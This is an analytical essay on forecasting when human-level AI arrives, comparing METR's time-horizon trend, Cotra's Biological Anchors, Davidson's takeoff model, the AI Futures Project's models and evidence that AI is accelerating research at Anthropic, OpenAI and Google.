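METR's formula assumes that doubling the time a task takes humans always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption when they re-analysed the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. They found that it holds fairly well, except among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

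GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes in 2023, and the best models reached an hour in early 2025, so much of that growth was on the easy stretch. This makes growth since 2023 look faster than the underlying improvement. It doesn't explain the pace since early 2025, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 were both already past 30 minutes, and the rough doubling time between them was still under four months. But if there is one easy stretch, there could be another, or an unusually hard one, between 27 hours and a work-year.

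Nathan Witkin, who wrote the Transformer article, thinks METR timed too few people, and too unrepresentative a group, for the human times to reveal much about skilled workers in general. By METR's own figures, the data is especially thin for long tasks. The January revision has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them and had to estimate the rest. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer on the method, mentions that one of the original paper's authors has replied to critics of the methodology and argued that the paper's central findings survive.

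A later re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports that reply as far as the slope is concerned. It tried several ways of accounting for uncertainty in the human times, and none changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The time horizons themselves were less reliable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make them 2.3 times too long or too short, and including people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28–47%.

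The slope is more reliable because overestimating every human time by the same factor moves the whole line up without changing its angle. Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they change the slope. For instance, if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

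Individual models are also hard to place on the curve. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a gap equal to 13 months of progress at a doubling every 3.6 months. The result was therefore compatible with both the old trend of doubling every seven months and a sudden leap. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggested in April that the chart might soon be obsolete.

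Adding longer tasks would narrow such intervals but is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' work and could easily cost over a million dollars. At the same rate, 50 work-year tasks would take 200,000 hours, or a hundred people working for a year. METR is unlikely to time people on such tasks, so even if the line reaches a work-year in 2028, it may be impossible to confirm this directly.

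Gary Marcus criticised METR's chart in 2025 for two other reasons. He considered the 50% success rate an arbitrary standard, and he doubted that the time a person needs for a task is a sensible measure of how hard it is for AI. Kwa and colleagues had partly answered the first objection by also calculating time horizons at 80% success, which were about five times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate. The 50% and 80% horizons don't always rise together, though. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% but did about as well as older models at 80%. But by the following spring, the best 80% time horizon had passed three hours.

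On the second point, Nguyen and Fithian's results mostly support METR. Apart from the flat stretch, the time people need for METR's tasks predicts fairly well how difficult those tasks are for AI. Marcus's doubt is more justified for tasks outside METR's collection. A person needs many minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers by hand, but less than a second to see that a cup is about to fall off a table. Ranking these tasks by human time would put them in the wrong order of difficulty for most machines.

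*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the more general objection that no measure of AI has a scale on which each extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, the way each extra degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Forecasters therefore have to choose the scale on which they draw a straight line. Time horizons lie close to a line when plotted by the logarithm of human hours, but the same results might curve on another reasonable scale, and extending them would then give a different date. The best argument for METR's scale is that growth on it has been fairly regular for seven years, which is evidence but doesn't explain why growth should stay regular.

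We can calculate how much some of these problems change the date. The table shows how much later AI would reach a target if a forecaster's starting point or standard were too generous. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports the tenfold difference in the second row as an upper estimate. It points out that METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist in the field could often do the same task much faster.

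| Correction | Factor | Delay, doubling every 3.6 months | Delay, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's human times are too long by the typical difference between people | 2.3 | 4 months | 8 months |
| AI has to match a specialist who is ten times faster | 10 | 12 months | 23 months |
| AI has to succeed 80% of the time, with the same gap as Opus 4.5 | 11 | 12 months | 24 months |

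Together, the last two corrections delay every date by about two years at the current pace and four years at the old one. That matters a great deal to someone planning for 2028, but only a sharp slowdown in the trend or the lack of a different kind of ability would turn a forecast of a few years into one of several decades.

### Work without clear feedback

A program can check the answer to every task on METR's curve. The November report also describes tests of models on work that depends on judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers rated the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, says that the researchers found none of the designs useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

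One likely reason is that reinforcement learning is much harder to use when success can't be defined exactly or takes a long time to judge, as with choosing a new research direction. A similar difference shows up in real work. In October, agents at OpenAI completed nearly half of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. This result suggests a time horizon of hours rather than days.

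Models have improved at judgement too. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A model can be borderline acceptable at this without producing anything useful, because a design can meet most of the requirements and still not be worth running.

These ratings can't be extrapolated the way time horizons can. We can't calculate a doubling time from a change from "clearly below" to "borderline above", or say how many more such steps it would take to reach the level of a good researcher. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

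A forecaster therefore has to decide how judgement relates to the curve. If judgement improves at a similar pace but two years behind, and models reach a work-year on checkable tasks in autumn 2028, they should reach comparable judgement in autumn 2030. If judgement instead depends on a way of learning from slow and unclear feedback that nobody has found, the curve could reach a work-year on schedule and still be of little use for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. The year-to-year progress in ratings fits the first possibility, but it would also fit the second if models are only learning the parts of judgement that overlap with checkable work. If METR's researchers began to run tests designed by models over the next year or two, that would be stronger evidence for the first.

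## Forecasts built from computing power and research speed

METR's curve shows how fast AI has improved, but not why. Some forecasters start from the causes, estimating how much computing power it would take to train human-level AI and how fast companies are gaining access to it, then calculating when companies will have enough. If data centres become harder to finance, forecasters can lower their estimate of how fast access is growing and recalculate the date, which they can't do with a line drawn through test results. But an error in any of the estimates also makes the date wrong.

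### Biological Anchors

In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, then one of its senior researchers, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. In her report, usually called Biological Anchors, she estimated how many operations it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020, and when someone would be able and willing to pay for them. For comparison, GPT-3, the most advanced AI of the time, had taken about 10^23 operations to train.

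Nobody could measure how much computing was needed, so she based her estimate on biology. In simplified form, her main calculation went like this:

1. The human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second, though anything from 10^13 to 10^16 is plausible.
2. An AI built with 2020 methods might need about ten times as many, or 10^16.
3. A network of that size would have to learn from about 10^13 examples. At one second per example, that makes 10^16 × 10^13, or 10^29 operations. Cotra's central figure was slightly higher, at 10^30.
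4. Some skills give slower feedback. If the AI has to work for a day before it finds out how well it did, each example lasts 86,400 seconds, and training takes about 10^35 operations.

Cotra didn't know how slow the feedback would be, or whether brain size was the right comparison, so she used several comparisons. She weighted each by roughly her probability that it described how to succeed with the least computing power.

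| Comparison | Weight |
|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 12 days | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 32 years | 15% |
| Network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has room for | 10% |
| All the computing one brain does while growing up, about 10^24 operations before adjustments | 5% |
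| All the computing animal brains did during evolution, about 10^41 operations | 10% |
| None of these is enough | 10% |

Cotra used three growth rates to project the supply side. After 2025, she expected spending on the largest training run to double about every two years and the price of computing to halve every two and a half. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. Forecasters multiply computing power by these algorithmic efficiency gains and call the product effective compute. At Cotra's rates, it grows each year by a factor of about 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.3, or roughly 2.5.

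If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a gap of *n* powers of ten closes in *n*/log₁₀ *g* years. GPT-3's training compute is twelve powers of ten short of 10^35 operations, so at 2.5 times a year the gap closes in about 30 years, or around 2050. Cotra's full calculation let the growth rates change over time and combined all the comparisons, but gave a similar answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* lists her odds as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

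### One bad input

By 2026, a median in the 2050s looked much too late to most forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains why, using a 2025 report card by John Crox that compared a later model with data from Epoch AI. Cotra had been nearly right about spending and the price of computing, so she had more or less predicted the boom in data centres. She did not account for companies training their models for longer. Her big mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when they became about 200% more efficient, or three times as efficient.

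According to the retrospective, effective compute grew 10.7 times a year, while Cotra had expected 3.6. At those rates, growth by twelve powers of ten takes about 12 years instead of 22. However, the retrospective also uses 3.6 for the growth in computing power alone, which multiplied by 3.0 for better algorithms gives about 10.7. The 3.6 is harder to reproduce as Cotra's expected total, because her rates for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.5. Crox also gives about 2.5 for the later model, against a measured total of about 12. With Crox's figures, the wait falls from 30 years to 11. Both sets of numbers lead to the same conclusion, but the original error may have been larger than the retrospective suggests.

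Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. That is a halving every 16 months, or an improvement of about 70% a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate, because she expected a broad ability to be harder to improve than performance on one well-defined test. Later research found that apparent progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had warned in her report that she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress."

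If we take 3.6 as the expected total and replace only the 1.3 for algorithms with 3.0, growth rises to 8.3 times a year and the gap closes in 13 years. Scott Alexander, who wrote the retrospective, finds this encouraging, because correcting that one number would have given Cotra a date in the early 2030s. But human-level AI hasn't arrived by most definitions, so he can only compare the corrected date with what other forecasters now believe, and if they are all making the same mistake, the corrected model contains it too.

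### How the objections fared

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He didn't trust the biological comparisons, and he argued that if deep learning wasn't going to succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better first, making the calculation irrelevant. An early date is more likely if there are two ways to reach it. If present methods have a 30% chance of succeeding by some year, and a new approach has an independent 30% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51%.

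Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made. In another essay, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the method as a way to set limits on the date. Someone who treated 2052 as a rough latest date would have been misled less than someone who treated it as a best guess.

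Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, but it is less clear that he was right about the reason. Alexander counts only one change of pace since the report, in 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length, and he doesn't think it was the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind. Critics of the retrospective reply that it was. Earlier GPT models had each used about a hundred times as much computing as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4, so much of its improvement must have come from something other than added computing.

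The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that an elaborate report could depend on one or two rough guesses. He mainly meant the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, which has caused no problems so far. The guess that mattered turned out to be Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress, which he criticized only in passing for having very little basis.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for such inputs. If Cotra had thought effective compute was equally likely to grow by a factor of 2.5, 5 or 10.7 each year, a gap of twelve powers of ten would have closed in 30, 17 or 12 years. A date around 2032 would then have had a one-in-three chance, rather than the roughly 10% she gave to a date that early.

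The estimate of how much computing AI needs has also drawn criticism. To allow for the difference between brains and machines, Cotra looked partly at how well other inventions compare with nature's, such as dialysis machines with kidneys. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports David Schneider-Joseph's observation that most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of AI in 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. That answer can't be right for all those years, because even at Cotra's cautious rate of algorithmic progress, the computing needed would fall by a factor of about 250 in twenty years.

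*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that her estimates of the computing power needed span more than 20 powers of ten, and doubts that such a wide range should make anyone much less uncertain. The range in years depends on how fast computing power grows. Growing by 20 powers of ten takes 50 years at 2.5 times a year, but only 19 years at 10.7 times a year. Faster growth brings the date forward and means that mistakes about the brain shift it by fewer years.

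Forecasters may reject a model's result even when it uses their own estimates. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put superforecasters' 2022 tournament predictions about prices and spending into Cotra's model, which gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the median superforecaster gave 3.75%. To be consistent, they had to believe that AI needs far more computing power than Cotra thought, or that it mainly lacks something else.

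### When AI helps with the research

Cotra's growth rates didn't depend on what AI could do. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) added this dependence. In his model, AI can do a growing share of the economy's tasks as effective compute rises. Some of those tasks are in AI and chip research, so AI begins to speed up the growth of effective compute. Investors also spend more once they see that AI is useful.

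Davidson assumed that AI would need about 10^36 operations to do every task with 2022 algorithms. He estimated that going from 1% of tasks to 20% would take a 100-fold increase in computation, and that going from 20% to 100% would take a further 10,000-fold increase. If computation grew 2.5-fold a year, the second increase would take ten years. According to Astral Codex Ten, it takes about three years in his model, and clearly superhuman AI follows within another year.

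Once AI does all the research, the pace of progress depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the model, each doubling of the total research done so far doubles the efficiency of algorithms 1.25 times. More efficient algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If the figure were below 1 instead of 1.25, each doubling would take longer than the last, even with AI doing all the research.

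According to Alexander's retrospective, this feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox made two changes to Davidson's model to get the 2030 date that the retrospective attributes to measured growth rates. Putting in those growth rates alone moved full automation from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also assumed that the AI of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which cut the computing needed for full automation from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32. He admitted that this second change was more debatable. A forecaster who thinks those systems did much less than 2.5% of the research, or that the last tasks will be unusually hard, can accept every measured growth rate and still get a date well after 2030.

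### AI 2027 and a physicist's objections

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* together with a model of when AI would become a superhuman coder, able to do an AI company's programming far faster and more cheaply than its staff. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a co-author of the scenario, suggests reading it as a fast case, at roughly the 80th percentile for speed. In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal criticized the model in detail.

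One of its two methods extended METR's time horizons. The forecasters gave about 40% of the weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. They began with a time horizon of 15 minutes, at 80% success, and a first doubling of 4.5 months. The total time for all later doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months.

So within 45 months of early 2025, the time horizon doubles infinitely many times and becomes infinite, whatever its starting value. One reader changed the initial time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median of 2035 for superhuman coders. The forecasters had also given no range for the 10%, although it was one of the most important numbers in the model.

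Titotal found other problems. Run backwards, the model implied that AI had sped up research since 2022 by much more than one of the forecasters believed. In the second method, the simulation used the forecasters' own guesses for a step that seemed to depend on a curve fitted to scores on a research test. Titotal also drew six curves that arguably fitted the data, and their dates for superhuman coders ranged from less than a year away to never.

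The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed to fix several. Lifland and Kokotajlo still thought that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and Lifland later added that the corrections might move his median significantly. They also challenged others to build a better model. Titotal had declined to propose one and instead advised people to choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty.

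The objection to the curve seems decisive, because a model that gives nearly the same date whether it starts from a nanosecond or a quarter of an hour hardly uses the measurement it is supposed to extend. The objection leaves the date uncertain but doesn't show that it is late. Most of titotal's own six curves reached superhuman coders within ten years, though titotal pointed out that this was because they all assumed present trends would continue.

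The model gave a median arrival date of December 2028 for superhuman coders, but Lifland's own forecast was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found.

### The AI Futures Model

The group replaced its model in December 2025. Isshiki gives the new model's representative dates as May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, about four years later than before. He attributes the shift to more careful modelling of limits on electricity, data centres and chips.

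The new model was still sensitive to the shape of the time-horizon curve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 adjustable numbers in it and reports that changing one of them, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight adjustable numbers, which makes it easier to see which assumption produces the date, though not necessarily more accurate.

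In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two ways of estimating how far away the Automated Coder is. In one, they project AI companies' revenue forward. In the other, which they prefer, they project how much AI speeds up programmers. They assume that the gain over working without AI grows exponentially. This gain is the speed-up minus 1, so it equals 1 when AI makes programmers twice as fast.

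Kokotajlo estimated that the present speed-up is 2, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder arrives at a speed-up of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. If the present speed-up were only 1.04, which he considered about the lowest plausible value, the date would be spring 2030. If it were 4, as Anthropic's employees reported in a survey, the date would be autumn 2027. The starting value is very uncertain, but the date moves by less than three years across this range, provided that the gain keeps doubling every five months.

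All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence, since he had guessed the inputs without calculating what they implied. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, which also share a model of how fast effective compute grows. If that growth slows, all three dates would move later. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their views.

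The forecasters then adjusted the model's output by hand. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. Brendan Halstead lowered these to 60% and 80%, partly to account for unknown factors. Lifland also moved his dates later, because the model might still contain mistakes and companies might run short of suitable training data.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared events with their own scenario and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the estimate was 70–90%. They calculated that at 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. This check doesn't depend on the newer model's inputs, but it assumes that the scenario's later steps are in roughly the right proportions, which nobody can check yet.

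By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). On 10 November, the group moved its dates again after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues now all expect AI that can replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

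The group estimated from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. The group ran the model with many different inputs and kept only the runs that matched the new estimate. In those runs, the median date for the AI researcher was February 2027. When the group also required the runs to show a smaller speed-up in May, the dates were later.

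This procedure works if the model is sound and the group was only wrong about its inputs. But a very surprising result is also evidence that something is wrong with the model. Suppose someone was 80% sure that the model's structure was right, and thought the result had a 4% chance if it was right and a 30% chance if it was wrong. After the result, the chance that the structure is wrong rises from 20% to about 65%, because 0.2 × 30% is nearly twice 0.8 × 4%. The surviving runs are then a poor guide to the date. The group looked for the source of the error and reached no firm conclusion.

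The estimate may also be too high. METR thought that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, AI's contribution would be a speedup of only about 1.2 times, which is much easier to reconcile with the group's August dates.

### Multiplying the steps

Other forecasters list the steps required and multiply their probabilities. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) considered AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than it costs to have a human do it. They estimated the probability of each step happening by 2043, assuming the earlier steps succeed.

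| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running AI costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't prevent it | 70% |
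| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
| Economic depressions don't prevent it | 95% |

Multiplying the chances of each step gives 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a method like this is "almost fated to produce low odds." They warn that the forecaster might overlook alternative routes, or might estimate each chance without really assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded.

Ignoring earlier successes can make a forecast far too low. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI development is easy, with each of ten steps having a 95% chance of success, and an 80% chance that it is hard, with each step having a 50% chance. On average, each step then has a 59% chance, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.5%. But the true chance that all ten succeed is about 12%, nearly all of it from the easy case. After nine successes, a forecaster should be almost certain that development is easy and give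 the last step a chance close to 95%, rather than 59%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided both errors, and they did adjust their estimates for the success of earlier steps. For example, they expected a higher risk of war and faster construction of chip factories in a world where AI was close. But it is hard to imagine eight steps succeeding and then judge the ninth without being influenced by how unlikely it seems today.

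Some of their inputs are also open to dispute. They thought the brain did 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's central estimate, and this is a main reason they gave the step on running costs only a 16% chance. Even if that step were certain, the total would be only 2.5%, so no single number explains the result. But someone who now gives 90% to each of the first three steps, 80% to robots, and 80% to chips and power, and keeps the original figures for the other five steps, gets about 18%.

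Their definition is also stricter than most. AI that matched every expert at desk work wouldn't meet it if robots still worked poorly or there weren't enough chips to run the AI widely. A forecaster can therefore accept a low chance of AI meeting this definition by 2043 and still expect human-level AI at cognitive work much sooner.

### Where the unknown ideas go

All these forecasts have to deal with discoveries that nobody has made yet, and they do so in different ways.

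| Forecast | Treatment of unknown breakthroughs |
|---|---|
| Biological Anchors | Part of a smooth rate of algorithmic progress, plus a 10% chance that none of the comparisons is enough |
| Davidson's 2023 model | Part of a smooth rate that rises as AI joins the research |
| AI Futures Model | Part of a similar rate, with adjustments by hand afterwards |
| Simple extension of programmers' speed-up | None, except as far as past ones shaped the trend |
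| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Separate chances of 60% for algorithms and 40% for fast learning |

Assuming a smooth rate of progress is reasonable for ideas that make existing methods more efficient. The threefold yearly gain already includes the effects of many such ideas. Cotra could estimate how fast they would come without knowing what they were, though her estimate of the rate was wrong.

Measuring AI progress as an amount of computing works less well if human-level AI requires an idea that present algorithms lack. Davidson's model assumes that present algorithms would produce human-level AI if someone ran them with enough computing, even if the amount were astronomical. If Byrnes is right that language models lack the brain's learning algorithm, there may be no such amount, and calculating when companies will reach it can't give a date for human-level AI. The AI Futures Project also doubts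 that one number can summarise AI progress, and described the idea that a single quantity of training compute determines ability as "increasingly fraught".

Forecasters can give this possibility its own probability, but they have little evidence for choosing the number. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write "Hard to say" before giving a 60% chance that the missing algorithms will be invented. Cotra's 10% chance that every comparison fails was also a judgement, and so was Halstead's decision to move about ten percentage points of his forecast for the Automated Coder beyond January 2035.

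## Evidence from AI used in research and at work

The models of self-accelerating research assume that AI will speed up work at AI companies. Since the summer of 2026, outsiders have had some evidence about whether it does. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for tasks their staff gave to AI, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal records.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast was possible.

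METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this number had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had previously published because METR included models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could have concluded that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept the same pace.

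METR was confident that Anthropic's training compute had not begun to grow faster, so compute growth could not explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would be 1.2 times as fast. AI would therefore make progress about 1.7 times (2/1.2) as fast as it would otherwise be, which matches the estimate that led the AI Futures Project to move its dates. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

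People still direct the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that they mostly use models as assistants, though METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more. Anthropic also measures how much of its AI research and development is automated. By August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that "led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction with a person overseeing it. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area.

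In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

Even an accurate answer wouldn't show how much faster the company was progressing. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and half deciding what to test and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding instantaneous, she can finish projects at most twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. If the projects also have to wait for available chips, the gain is smaller. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Thomas Kwa tried to work backwards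 from the amount of code Anthropic produces and arrived at the estimate in the title, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions. Researchers can also use extra code to test more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

### Other explanations, and missing evidence

The doubling could partly reflect what METR measured. The tests in the index are easy to check, so the score may rise faster than models' usefulness in messier work. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison, so a return to the normal pace would look like an acceleration.

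The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), suggests that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. A company that starts behind can improve quickly by adopting methods others have already shown to work. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute as an explanation, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

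OpenAI's figures give some support to the idea of catching up. On its internal version of the same index, leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. These figures come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of OpenAI's November report. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, which is much less than double, although its researchers use AI heavily too. But the two rates come from different versions of the index, and the periods overlap. Epoch's period also starts after companies began training models to reason at length, so its rate may already include a speed-up that METR's earlier starting point leaves out.

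Outsiders can't settle this from METR's report. METR gave Anthropic about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

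Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement instead of the evidence. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* also reports a view of METR's that was inconvenient for Anthropic, that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

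In October, Anthropic separately gave six METR employees roughly the same access that its own risk assessors have, which may produce better evidence. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says they are allowed to publish without prior approval, but Anthropic can still withhold some details of how its models are built.

### Why a doubling matters for both claims

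If AI speeds up AI research, the curve of AI progress can get steeper without any outside cause. Suppose the remaining progress to human-level AI would take four years at Anthropic's old pace. At twice that pace, it would take two years. If the pace starts at twice the old one and keeps doubling every year, it would take about 15 months.

METR looked for obstacles that might prevent further progress over the next 12 months, such as too little data, too few chips for experiments or too little room to improve algorithms. It found no evidence of a serious obstacle, but its view had changed several times during the investigation and it was not confident in its conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

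Forecasters should be careful not to count this acceleration twice. AI was already helping to build the latest models on METR's time-horizon curve, so extending the curve includes AI's current help. Only a further increase in that help would be a reason to expect an earlier date than the extended curve gives.

People who believe that human-level AI still needs one or two big ideas should expect those ideas sooner if AI speeds up the search. If ideas as important as the transformer arrive once every nine years on average, the chance of at least one in the next three years is 28%. If AI doubled that rate, the chance would rise to 49%, and the chance of getting two, one after the other, would rise from 4.5% to 14%.

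But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and the rate of big discoveries may not have doubled too. If AI is only making researchers faster at improving current methods, the chance of finding the missing idea could still be 28%. It could even fall if fast progress with those methods draws researchers away from looking for new ones.

### Tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam thinks benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI and Google have both estimated how often AI succeeds at tasks their own researchers give it, based on how long the tasks would take a person. From these data, Naam calculated that AI completes 80% of tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools.

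Naam used a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon on METR's tasks doubles with every five points on the Epoch index. This gives time horizons of roughly six hours for Google, 41 times as long as its own figure, and nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as its own.

A gap of up to ten times is unsurprising, because AI companies employ specialists, who work faster than the programmers METR timed. That would leave a factor of three to four unexplained. If the whole gap stayed constant, it would delay dates based on METR's curve by only about a year and a half at the present pace, because gaps of 33 and 41 times are each a little over five doublings. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's 80% figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did.

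OpenAI describes the same period as one of rapid improvement. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March.

Both descriptions can be right because they refer to different levels of reliability. The table applies METR's formula to OpenAI's four percentages, treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long. The calculation is rough, especially in the 80% row, which extrapolates well beyond the task lengths that the percentages cover.

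| Chance of success | Task length in March | Task length in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 25% | 2.5 hours | 12 hours | 4.6 times |

The task length at which agents succeed 50% of the time doubled about every five months, somewhat more slowly than on METR's tests, while the length at which they succeed 80% of the time hardly changed. Agents became much more likely to complete long tasks but still failed at many short ones.

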